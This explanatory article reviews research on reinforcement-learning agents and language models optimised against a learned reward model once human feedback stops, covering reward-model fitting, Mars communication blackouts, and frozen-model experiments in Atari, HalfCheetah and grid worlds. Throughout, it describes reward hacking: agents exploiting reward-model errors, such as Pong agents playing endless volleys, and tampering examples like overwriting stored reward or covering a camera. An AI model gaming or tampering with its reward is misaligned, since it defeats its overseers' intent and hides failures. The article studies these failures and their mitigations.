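# Running an agent on a learned reward model after human feedback stops

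## Reward models, human refresh and loss of contact

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent (a program that chooses actions) observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, so nobody has to supply one separately.

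Most tasks have no built-in score. For example, nobody has a formula for identifying a well-scrambled egg from a robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough formula often satisfies the formula but ruins the egg. One alternative is to have people judge samples of the agent's behaviour and to fit a neural network, called the reward model, to their judgements. The reward model then provides rewards in place of a person. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this as splitting the problem in two, with the reward model learning from people what to achieve and the agent learning how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

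Normally, people keep judging the agent's new behaviour while it trains, and their judgements go into retraining the reward model. This process is called human refresh. When the refresh ends but optimisation continues, the agent is out of contact, meaning that no human judgement or correction can reach it. Its reward model may be frozen, with parameters that no longer change, or may keep changing with no person involved. Either way, the agent can drift from the true reward, which is the score the people concerned would give its behaviour if they could judge it.

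### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues (2017) introduced a widely used method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots while hiding the real score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and marked which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers chose comparisons because, in at least some domains, people found them easier to give than absolute scores.

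To get from comparisons to scores they used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for rating things by pairwise contests. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum. Write A and B for the scores of two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

where exp(A) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power A. Take scores of 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with a gap in points standing for a chance of winning.

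Fitting the model means adjusting the network until its predicted probabilities match people's choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training lowers the total penalty over all comparisons. To account for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the first clip's predicted probability from 73% to about 71% and caps all predictions at 95%, however far apart the scores are.

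The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. The labels therefore don't determine the overall level of the reward. This is harmless, and Christiano and colleagues normalized the rewards to an average of zero.

Labels also leave scores undetermined for behaviour that people have not labelled, which is less harmless. Suppose people have compared a thousand clips of a robot walking and none of it lying on its back. Two networks can make the same predictions for every labelled pair, and so have the same fitting penalty. Each will still score the robot on its back, and the two scores can be very different. The same problem can arise with labelled behaviour. If people compared walking clips only with other walking clips, and swimming clips only with other swimming clips, the labels don't determine whether walking scores higher than swimming, because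 adding ten to every swimming clip's score changes no prediction about the labelled pairs.

Leike and colleagues note that machine learning models tend to give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they were trained on. A distribution shift is a difference between those inputs and the ones the model later receives. A reward model has to work on unfamiliar inputs too, because it should steer the agent towards good situations the agent has never visited and away from bad ones. Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution. As fallbacks, they suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a human operator, or widening the training data until it covers every relevant case. Only the second can help an agent that is out of contact, and people have to widen the data before contact is lost.

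### The loop, and what remains of it

In the 2017 experiments, three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to increase predicted reward. The second picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The third refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far and passed the new parameters to the first.

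The human labour was modest, with people judging less than 1% of what the agents did and spending between half an hour and five hours on a task. Agents on eight simulated robot tasks nearly matched agents trained on the real reward after 700 comparisons per task. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave more mixed results. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble (several separately trained reward models) and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They call this disagreement a crude approximation to uncertainty, and selecting pairs this way made the results worse in some tasks.

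The source of the clips seems to matter more than the number of labels. The clips show the agent's current behavior, so if the policy finds a trick that earns a high predicted reward but that a person would dislike, the trick appears in later clips and people rate it lower. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting feedback during training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

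When human labelling stops, the policy keeps training as before, because neither it nor its learning algorithm needs a person. The agent's behaviour moves away from the last clips anyone saw, but the reward model no longer updates. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including behaviour it scores too high by mistake. Leike and colleagues observe that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models because nobody corrects the loopholes, and they reproduce an Atari run in which the predicted score rose while the game score plummeted.

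A frozen reward model stays as accurate as it was when labelling stopped, as long as the agent's behaviour resembles what people labelled. An agent halfway through learning a familiar task may well keep improving for some time. How long it improves must be measured, and probably depends a good deal on how the agent uses the model.

### Ways of running without labels

In the simplest setup, the policy keeps learning from a frozen reward model. Every update optimises against the same errors in the reward model, so the pressure on those errors builds up over time.

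Alternatively, the policy stays fixed and a planner uses the reward model to score several possible courses of action and choose the best. In *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020) designed an exploring robot that works this way and tested it in simulation. The robot occasionally sends images to a scientist over a low-bandwidth link, learns from the replies what is interesting, and follows the path with the highest predicted interest. It keeps asking for labels throughout the mission. If the link were cut, the same planner could continue with its last reward model. It would still favour paths that the model overrates, but this is probably the milder case because the error does not accumulate in the policy from one plan to the next.

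Some agents that pursue several objectives need a reward signal even after deployment. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) recommends using a learned reward model when that signal is unavailable. This model should be easier to fit than one of human preferences, because it can learn directly from the real rewards available during training.

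In the remaining arrangement, the reward model keeps changing, with the system's own judgements as labels. For example, a language model may grade its own answers and then train on the grades. A system may also consult a simulated overseer instead of a human one, using a model that predicts what the human would say. If that model retrains on its own predictions, its mistakes become part of its training data.

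Three things can go wrong in these arrangements. Extrapolation error is the reward model's error on behaviour unlike anything in its training data. Overoptimisation is optimising a reward model past the point where the true reward stops rising and starts to fall. Reward tampering is interfering with the process that computes the reward. Unlike overoptimisation, extrapolation error exists even if nothing optimises the reward model.

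Tampering differs from reward gaming, in which the agent exploits errors in a reward model that it leaves intact. Leike and colleagues treat both as forms of reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot's reward model might score camera images of a room. The robot is gaming if it learns to push the dirt into a pattern that the model wrongly scores as clean, and tampering if it overwrites the reward stored in the computer's memory. Leike and colleagues would also count covering the camera as tampering, because the reward is calculated from the camera's images.

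The remedies differ. Gaming is in principle curable with a more accurate reward model, although Leike and colleagues call doing so in practice arguably one of the biggest open questions in the field. Tampering calls for secure software, hardware and feedback channels. For an agent out of contact this makes quite a difference, since correcting the reward model takes fresh judgements that cannot arrive, whereas a lock on the memory keeps working with nobody present. (Whether anyone can build a good enough lock is another matter.)

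### When contact breaks

The clearest cases of limited contact are in space. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22.4 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*. Mars's rotation leaves the rovers without a line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day, and orbiters return the rovers' data about a dozen times a week. These delays would slow the refresh of a reward model. At the greatest distance, a label would arrive about 45 minutes after the clip was sent to Earth, even if the person judged it immediately.

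Blackouts happen about every 26 months, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars (conjunction) and disturbs the radio link. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long these interruptions would last at eight conjunctions between 2034 and 2049. The average is 11.8 days for a radio band that fails within 2 degrees of the Sun and 66.9 days for one that fails within 10 degrees. They conclude that every crewed Mars mission will have one disruption of two to three weeks.

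Mars spacecraft operators limit what their machines may do during a communications blackout. They stop sending commands because a spacecraft could act on a corrupted one, as NASA JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019) explains. In the 2019 conjunction, the Curiosity rover stopped driving and the other Mars spacecraft worked through simplified task lists. The latest break ran from 27 December 2025 to 20 January 2026. Curiosity's team had sent up the plan for it a couple of weeks before 22 December, according to Thompson's post of that date, *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762* (2025). Leaving an agent to optimise a reward model during a gap in human feedback would be close to the opposite policy.

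Contact can also end unexpectedly. NASA lost contact with the Mars orbiter MAVEN on 6 December 2025 and declared the mission over in June 2026.

The nearest equivalent on Earth is a software agent on a long unattended run. An agent that works through the night can take far more steps than anyone will read, and if it also learns from a reward model as it goes, it does so without human refresh. While nobody is checking, its situation is much the same as that of an agent behind the Sun, except that the link is intact and a person could in principle step in at any time.

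### What has flown

No published account describes a spacecraft or robot in the field that learned from an onboard reward model for a long period while out of contact. The absence of reports is weaker evidence about software agents, because companies don't have to publish how their agents learn after release.

The record for space missions is fairly complete. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) uses public information to list fourteen missions from 1998 to 2025 that carried some form of machine learning or AI. None of them learned from a reward model. The team's own small satellite trained a network in orbit to find the Moon in thermal images, then used it to point itself, but the training labels were sent up from Earth.

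Reinforcement learning has also been used in orbit, with the training completed on the ground. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that turns a small satellite to a chosen orientation. They trained it entirely in simulation, against a reward function rather than human judgements, and then uploaded it. They varied the simulated conditions widely because, they say, neural networks interpolate well but fail at extrapolation. They also fitted a monitor that switches the controller off if the satellite's readings leave preset limits. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, also flew a policy trained in simulation, on a free-flying robot aboard the space station. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) describes a more cautious setup, in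 which satellite software runs a finished policy and outputs only the actions that the agent would take if it were in control.

This kind of caution extends well beyond spaceflight. *Position* (2026) argues for agents that keep learning after release. It complains that many deployed systems run on fixed policies even though they have reliable feedback, such as revenue or click-through rates.

The closest match to this situation is a simulation study, *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez, 2026). The researchers trained agents to drive a rover, steer a spacecraft and fasten a bolt. Each agent had a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, with a reward predictor attached. The researchers then locked one of the rover's wheels, disabled three of the spacecraft's twelve thrusters, and bent the screwdriver by 15 degrees.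 For the next 60 minutes of simulated time, the agent got no rewards. The reward predictor stayed frozen, the world model learned how the damaged body moved, and the policy trained on trajectories that the world model generated.

Policies that did not adapt failed on all three tasks. Agents with the frozen reward predictor recovered at first, but then their performance became erratic and declined, most clearly in the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks. Agents that still received true rewards recovered almost as fully as agents retrained from scratch, so the damage alone doesn't explain the decline. Orsula and colleagues think that updating the world model probably shifted its internal representation away from the one the reward predictor had learned from. If so, the predictor's scores shifted even though its parameters were frozen, because its inputs had changed.

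All this took an hour, not much longer than a round-trip signal to Mars at its farthest. A learner this fast could go wrong during an ordinary signal delay, even without a blackout. The result warrants caution because the predictor learned from a simulator's rewards rather than human judgements, each task had only three runs, and the computation far exceeds what space-grade hardware can support.

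The rest of the evidence comes from experiments that researchers ran for other purposes, such as testing a learned reward for loopholes or making language models more helpful. Atari games are a convenient place to start because researchers can check the reward model against the game's score.

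## Game and simulated-robot agents trained on a reward model that no longer changes

The 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots included several ablations, each removing one part of the method to see how much it contributed. In one, humans provided labels only at the beginning, and the agent then continued training without new ones.

### Labels from the start of training only

In the full method, an Atari agent began with 500 comparisons between clips of an untrained policy. More comparisons followed at a rate that fell by about half each time the number of time steps doubled. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, this schedule balances the need for a good reward model from the start against the need for it to adapt as the agent reaches new states. For the "no online queries" ablation, Christiano and colleagues gathered 5,000 comparisons at the beginning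 of training and none afterwards, compared with 5,500 in total for the full method.

Agents did poorly when their reward model was trained only on early labels. The paper's example is Pong, in which two players use paddles to return a ball and score when the other misses. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they played extremely long volleys that kept repeating the same sequence of events.

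Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to changes in the states a policy visits as it learns. Labels from early in training cover situations that the agent soon stops encountering, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximises this part can behave bizarrely. They don't apply this explanation to Pong in detail, but it fits. A player pressing buttons at random misses most balls and hardly ever gets one past its opponent, so early clips probably show many lost points and few won ones. Comparisons of those clips can teach the reward model that missing is bad, but give it few chances to learn that winning a point is good.

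A shortage of labels probably isn't the explanation. In other runs, the researchers used synthetic labels, which a program generates by choosing the clip that earned more real reward. With 3,300 synthetic labels spread over training, Pong agents matched or came close to agents trained on the real score, so 5,000 early labels could do worse than a smaller number spread out.

The paper concludes that, in general, human feedback has to be intertwined with reinforcement learning. That is a broad conclusion to draw from this ablation, since the endless volleys appeared in only some runs. The Pong failure is also fairly mild, because a player who neither wins nor loses points is still doing better than a beginner. The ablation corresponds to an agent whose feedback stopped before it could play at all. If feedback stops later, the reward model has been trained on labels of much better play, so the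 agent should do better.

### A finished reward model and a new agent

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested a reward model that had received labels throughout a successful training run. They used nine games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They added the last three because random exploration makes almost no progress in them. To get past this, each agent first imitated recordings of an expert player and then trained on a reward model, much as in the 2017 work.

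The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over 50 million agent steps. Most experiments used synthetic labels. In some, the researchers also generated 1,000 extra comparisons automatically, by pairing the agent's early clips with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

For the frozen-model test, they took the reward model from the best run of each game, fixed its parameters, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents whose reward models had developed alongside them, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The paper plots one run for each of these games, and in each the predicted return rose while the game score fell sharply. The Atari run that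 Leike and colleagues reproduce comes from this test.

The new agents learned to collect predicted reward through play that lowered the real score, which is overoptimisation. If they had merely failed to learn, their predicted return would have stayed low too, instead of rising.

It is harder to say exactly how the agents did it, because Ibarz and colleagues published videos of the exploits but didn't describe them in words. In the paper's appendix, they give a partial explanation based on timing. Each label compares two whole clips of 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds), so it doesn't show which moment in a clip earned the points. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a character walks up to a key and takes it. A reward model that rewards the approach, a few steps too early, predicts the comparisons just as well as one that rewards taking the key. Over a long stretch of normal play the difference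 averages out, because an approach normally ends with the key. But an agent could also approach and back off repeatedly, collecting predicted reward each time without ever scoring. Ibarz and colleagues report in the appendix that the models matched the true reward less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and that this makes them hackable in games where an agent can exploit badly timed rewards.

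Leike and colleagues mention adversarial inputs as another possible source of loopholes. These are inputs with small distortions that cause large errors in a network's output. A game agent can change the screen only by playing, so it would have to find a way of playing that produces such an image. The Atari results don't show whether any agent did.

### Fit to the labels as a warning sign

A natural safeguard would be to check, before human feedback stops, how well the reward model predicts the labels it has. Ibarz and colleagues report this fit for eight of the nine games. They compare the model's average penalty per comparison with the lowest penalty any model could reach. This minimum is above zero because some labels are ties, and even a perfect prediction for a tie (50%) incurs a penalty of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

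| Penalty compared with the lowest possible | Much worse with a frozen model | No such drop reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly close to it | Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Beamrider, Breakout |
| 50% to 100% above it | Hero | Q\*bert, Seaquest |
| More than four times as high | None | Enduro |

Pong, the ninth game, had no such drop either. How well a reward model fit did not predict whether it would fail. Enduro's reward model had by far the worst fit. Ibarz and colleagues explain that points in Enduro build up continuously with the car's speed, so the model couldn't distinguish nearly identical clips that differed by one point. This was harmless because the model did learn to recognise important events such as crashes, which was enough for an agent to play well.

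A close fit can be just as misleading. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so in most comparisons neither clip contains any and the label is a tie. If 90% of labels are ties, the lowest possible average penalty is 0.9 × 0.693, or 0.624. A model that has learned nothing and scores every clip the same has a penalty of 0.693, only 11% higher. The few labels that aren't ties hardly affect the average, although the agent's behaviour depends on them almost entirely.

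Human error can't explain the failures either. Only one run per setup used real human labels, and Ibarz and colleagues chose the frozen models as the best of several runs, so these models almost certainly learned from error-free synthetic labels. Human labels would have added problems. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons, and they sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by losing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

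Six of the nine games showed no large drop, so a frozen reward model doesn't always fail within 50 million steps. The three failures were all in games where rewards are hard to find. When labels kept arriving, there were drops of the same kind, but none persisted.

The new agents started from scratch, whereas an agent that loses contact halfway through training would normally continue from its current policy, in which case problems should take longer to appear. Starting from scratch is still realistic in some cases, such as after severe damage or a switch to a better learning algorithm.

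### Relearning in HalfCheetah

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devote *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* to the frozen-model test, which they call relearning. They train a first agent and a reward model together, freeze the reward model, train a new agent on it from a random starting point, and measure the new agent by the true reward. They point out that most earlier work had measured only the first agent. Good behaviour from that agent doesn't prove that the reward model describes the task, because the model may only have given useful corrections along the path that agent took.

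Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward depends on running forward without using too much force. Every reward model learned from 2,000 synthetic comparisons, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the first agent trained between rounds, from about 20,000 steps (1 million in total) to about 160,000 (8 million in total). For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 relearning runs.

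Training the first agent for longer improved it but made the new agents worse. To find out why, McKinney and colleagues examined the clips in two of the datasets. The clips in the 1-million-step dataset ranged from bad running to good, while most of those in the 8-million-step dataset showed good running because the first agent had become competent early. The researchers hypothesise that the reward model then overfits to good running, because it learns fine distinctions between good strides but has little data on the transition from flailing to running.

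The reward model's scores for flailing are close to guesswork. This doesn't hurt the first agent, which passed that stage long ago, but a new agent starts there and needs scores that distinguish slightly promising flailing from hopeless flailing. The reward model became less useful for training a new agent as the first agent improved.

Keeping old labels gives only limited help to a new agent trained on a frozen reward model. In the 2017 Atari runs, the reward model trained on only the most recent 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough weight. By the end of a 5,500-label run, the earliest 2,500 had been dropped, which suited the current agent but would presumably have harmed a new one. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label, and their frozen models still failed in three games.

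Longer training isn't always harmful. McKinney and colleagues repeated the experiment in a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent starts in one corner and earns 10 points for reaching another corner. New agents did slightly better than the first agents, and training the first agents longer didn't noticeably hurt them. The researchers suggest that in such a small world, either the first agent finds the best policy and a new one does too, or the first agent explores too little and reward learning fails for both.

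For the same grid, the researchers also computed the EPIC distance, which measures how far a learned reward function is from the true one after removing differences that don't affect the best policy. This distance grew beyond 400,000 training steps, so by that measure the reward models were getting worse, but the new agents' behaviour didn't get worse with them.

### What an ensemble changed

A second environment is a 20-by-20 grid, split into an inside and an outside half by a wall with a two-cell gap. The agent earns reward for staying inside. A competent first agent stays there, so the labels contain very little about the outside. The reward model still scores every outside cell, and it gave some of them spuriously high scores, which McKinney and colleagues call reward delusions. If a delusion scores higher than anything inside, the best policy according to the reward model is to go outside.

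The researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward model directly instead of training the new agents by trial and error, so a new agent could not miss a delusion through poor exploration. Over 20 runs with a single reward model, some new agents did substantially better than the first agent, and almost as many did substantially worse, with close to zero true reward. With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first one. The first agents performed about the same with one model or five, so measuring only them would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

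Averaging helps because separately trained networks tend to be wrong in different places. As an idealised example, suppose each model's scores for about 200 outside cells contain independent random errors that follow a bell curve, and an error of two standard deviations is enough to make a cell look better than the room. A single model makes an error that large in 2.3% of cells, so four or five cells would be delusions. Averaging five models divides the standard deviation by the square root of five, about 2.24. An error of the same size is then 4.5 standard deviations out, and the chance that even one of the 200 cells reaches it is below one in a thousand.

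Real networks do worse than this because their errors are not independent. Models with the same design and overlapping data can all overrate the same cell, and averaging does not remove an error they share. McKinney and colleagues tested the remedy only in this grid and warn that what works in small experiments may not work in larger ones. Experiments with language models have since put ensembles through much more demanding tests. Still, an ensemble needs no human input once it is running, so it is one of the few remedies available to an agent that can no longer get human feedback.

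McKinney and colleagues note that if a policy that works passably in its training environment is good enough, one can keep the first agent and discard the reward model. Ending the agent's learning when human feedback ends saves compute and prevents later overoptimisation, but it also leaves the agent unable to adapt to changes such as a broken wheel.

### How a small error permits a large loss

These failures share an underlying mathematical problem. Fitting a reward model reduces its average error over the data, but the agent is then trained toward whatever behavior has the highest predicted reward, even where there is little data. The resulting shortfall, called regret, is the difference between the true reward of the best possible policy and that of the policy the agent learns. Regret can be as large as possible even when the reward model's average error is very small.

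An imaginary warehouse robot can spend its time in three places. The table shows how often each place appears in the data, its true reward per step, and the reward model's prediction.

| Place | Share of data | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing bench | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor | 9.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Loading pit | 0.1% | −1 | 2 |

The reward model is exactly right about the bench and the corridor. It is off by 3 on the pit, but the pit makes up only one thousandth of the data, so the average error is 0.003, an excellent fit by ordinary standards. If people compared randomly chosen pairs of moments from these data, only about 0.2% of the pairs would include the pit, and the model could correctly predict people's choices in all the others.

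A new agent now optimises the model for 100 steps. If we ignore travel time, the best policy under the model is to sit in the pit, for a predicted total of 200. The true total is −100. Staying at the bench would have earned 100, so the regret is 200, and no policy could do worse.

The robot that produced the data averages a true reward of 0.899 per step and a predicted reward of 0.902. Checking the reward model against this robot's behaviour would therefore show almost perfect agreement. Relearning tests are used because this check can't detect the problem.

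The rarer the pit is in the data, the lower the model's average error must be to guarantee that it scores the pit below the bench. The model scores the pit above the bench only if its errors on the two places add up to more than 2. If the pit makes up one thousandth of the data, such a mistake raises the average error by at least 0.002, so an average error below 0.002 would rule it out. If the pit makes up one ten-thousandth, the average error would have to be below 0.0002. If the robot never visited the pit, a model with zero error on its data could still score the pit wrongly, so fitting the data more closely would not protect a new agent.

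Limiting how far the policy may move from the data works better. If the new agent may visit each place at most ten times as often as the data do, it can spend at most 1% of its time in the pit and will spend the rest at the bench. Its true reward is then 0.98 per step, and over 100 steps it loses 2 points instead of 200. The limit requires a record of the earlier behaviour but no new labels. However, if the data hardly contain the best policy, the limit keeps the agent away from that policy too.

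*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proves a guarantee that depends on how accurately the agent estimates return. The agent compares two possible future policies, one that learns from a new experience and one that ignores it, and accepts the experience if the policy that learns from it has at least as high an estimated return. If both estimates are within ε of the true returns, accepting the experience leads to a true return at most 2ε lower than ignoring it would. The worst case occurs when the estimate is ε too high for the policy the agent picks and ε too low for the one it rejects.

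The guarantee requires the estimate to be accurate for every policy under comparison, including policies nobody has tried. For the warehouse robot, the average error on the data is 0.003 per step, but for a policy of sitting in the pit, the estimate is 200 and the true return is −100. This means ε has to be at least 300, so the guarantee allows a loss of 600, although the largest possible loss is 200. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ensures a small ε in general. They try to keep it small by starting with data free of exploits.

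An incomplete reward model might avoid these problems if no policy change that raised its expected total could lower the expected total of the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) calls such a substitute reward unhackable and shows that leaving some terms out of the true reward usually doesn't produce one.

Suppose the Pong agents' reward model had learned to subtract points lost but not to add points won. A player who wins ten points and loses five would have a true score of 5 and a predicted score of −5. If the player switched to endless volleys, in which nobody scores, the predicted score would rise to 0 and the true score would fall to 0. Optimising the reward model would make the player worse, even though the model correctly penalises lost points.

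The definition is also stricter than requiring the model to rank the best policy first. If the loading pit had a predicted reward of 0.5 instead of 2, the bench would have the highest predicted reward, and an agent that optimised perfectly would go there. But moving from the corridor to the pit would still raise predicted reward by 0.5 and lower true reward by 1, so the model would still be hackable. An agent partway through training could make that move, and whether it then went on to the bench would depend on how well it explored.

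### Relearning tests since 2025

Few of the newer tests use a reward model that learned from human feedback and then stopped receiving it, but several are relevant to parts of that case.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preference comparisons to correct an imperfect reward function instead of learning the whole task from labels. It evaluates a corrected reward function by the true return of policies trained on it, averaged over three random seeds. Three seeds are too few to reliably catch failures that appear only in some runs, such as the endless volleys in Pong.

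Opryshko and colleagues ran experiments in four grid worlds and three simulated-robot tasks, all with opportunities for exploits. One of their comparisons was a policy that stopped learning after its initial training, which gives an idea of how much performance is lost by stopping altogether. In the robot tasks, this policy did substantially worse than an agent trained on the true reward. However, its initial training for those tasks used only data from random actions, so an agent that was well trained before it stopped learning would probably lose less.

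In all seven tasks, agents that kept learning but used the method described above to reject suspect experiences performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. These agents were still getting feedback, because the environment kept supplying rewards and their reward model kept updating. Their reward model was also easier to train than a model of human preferences, since the data included a numerical target for every step.

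Some recent robot studies use general-purpose reward models, which judge from images whether a robot has done its task. In an example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text) was used to judge whether a robot had fitted a nut. The model often classed the task as complete before it was. As the agent trained on these outputs, its predicted reward rose, but it never completed the task. The model had not been trained on human judgements of the task, so the example shows how false positives affect a policy, but it is weaker evidence of how often a model fitted to such judgements would produce them.

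*CriticHack* (2026) mentions a smaller case in describing the origin of its starting policy. An earlier update had trained the policy for 600 steps on recorded data, giving more weight to data that a learned reward model called Robometer scored highly. Failures involving the wrong object rose from 1 in 32 trials to 7 in 32. These counts are small, but the update was also short, and the policy could not explore for exploits during it.

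The computation required is probably one reason such tests are scarce. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rules out training policies on its learned reward functions and measuring how they perform, because training any policy in its environments takes too much computation. Instead, it measures how closely the learned and true reward functions agree in ranking a set of trajectories. The paper considers it an advantage that this comparison covers all the trajectories and doesn't focus on the highest-ranked ones.

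That is reasonable for judging how well a reward function describes the task. But if an agent will optimise the reward function unsupervised, the trajectories that matter are the highest-ranked ones, because training will lead the agent to them. The paper asks for a large and diverse set of trajectories, and a set that included a robot sitting in the loading pit would expose the error at once. However, somebody has to think of the pit first, and in the Atari games it was the new agents that found the loopholes.

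## Language models optimised against a fixed reward model

Written answers, unlike Atari games, have no built-in score to check a frozen reward model against. Tracking their quality through a long optimisation run would take more human judgements than most projects can collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting them by using a large reward model in place of people and treating its scores as the true reward.

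### The gold reward model

The stand-in, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on training language models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and set 10% aside for testing. They then used the labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they froze a proxy, optimised a language model against it, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model, whose scores did not influence the optimisation.

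The experiments optimised the language model against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output, so the language model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the language model trains on the proxy's scores.

The experiments measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the answers the optimised policy gives, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is measured in nats. If every answer the policy gives is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

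### Two curves with a peak

Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. The formulas that fitted best were:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

*a* and *b* are constants fitted to each set of runs. Roughly, *a* is the rate at which optimisation improves results early on, and *b* determines how quickly that benefit declines.

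As an illustration, take *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

The score peaks at *d* = 5 and falls back to its starting value of zero at *d* = 10, beyond which the policy is worse than it was before optimisation. In general, the score peaks at *d* = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The values of *a* and *b* used here make the arithmetic easy but are not realistic, since reaching *d* = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. The largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a *d* of about 3.2.

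The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, it peaks at *d* = 2.7 and returns to zero at *d* = 7.4. The constants for the two methods are not comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to *d* = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

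Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which was a fairly demanding test. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from low to high divergence, but they had already seen the high-divergence data when they chose that formula.

Random error in the proxy would not by itself make the gold score peak and then fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Picking answers with high proxy scores then favours both quality and luck, so on average the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation error. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a proxy could learn to reward length without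 limit, and optimisation would eventually produce answers too long to be useful.

Their appendix shows the results of best-of-n sampling with a small proxy on one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy scores "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score is 0.48. With 100 samples, the top answer is about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it is about potholes, and the gold score is back up to 0.55. Gold scores on single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model also scores the pothole answer above the sponge, which few people would, so the gold score is itself an imperfect measure of what people want.

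### Model size and label count

Larger proxies did better under both methods. In reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted proxies of every size, while *b* shrank as the proxy grew. In the formula, a smaller *b* gives a higher and later peak. The changes were smooth enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak score from the proxy's size.

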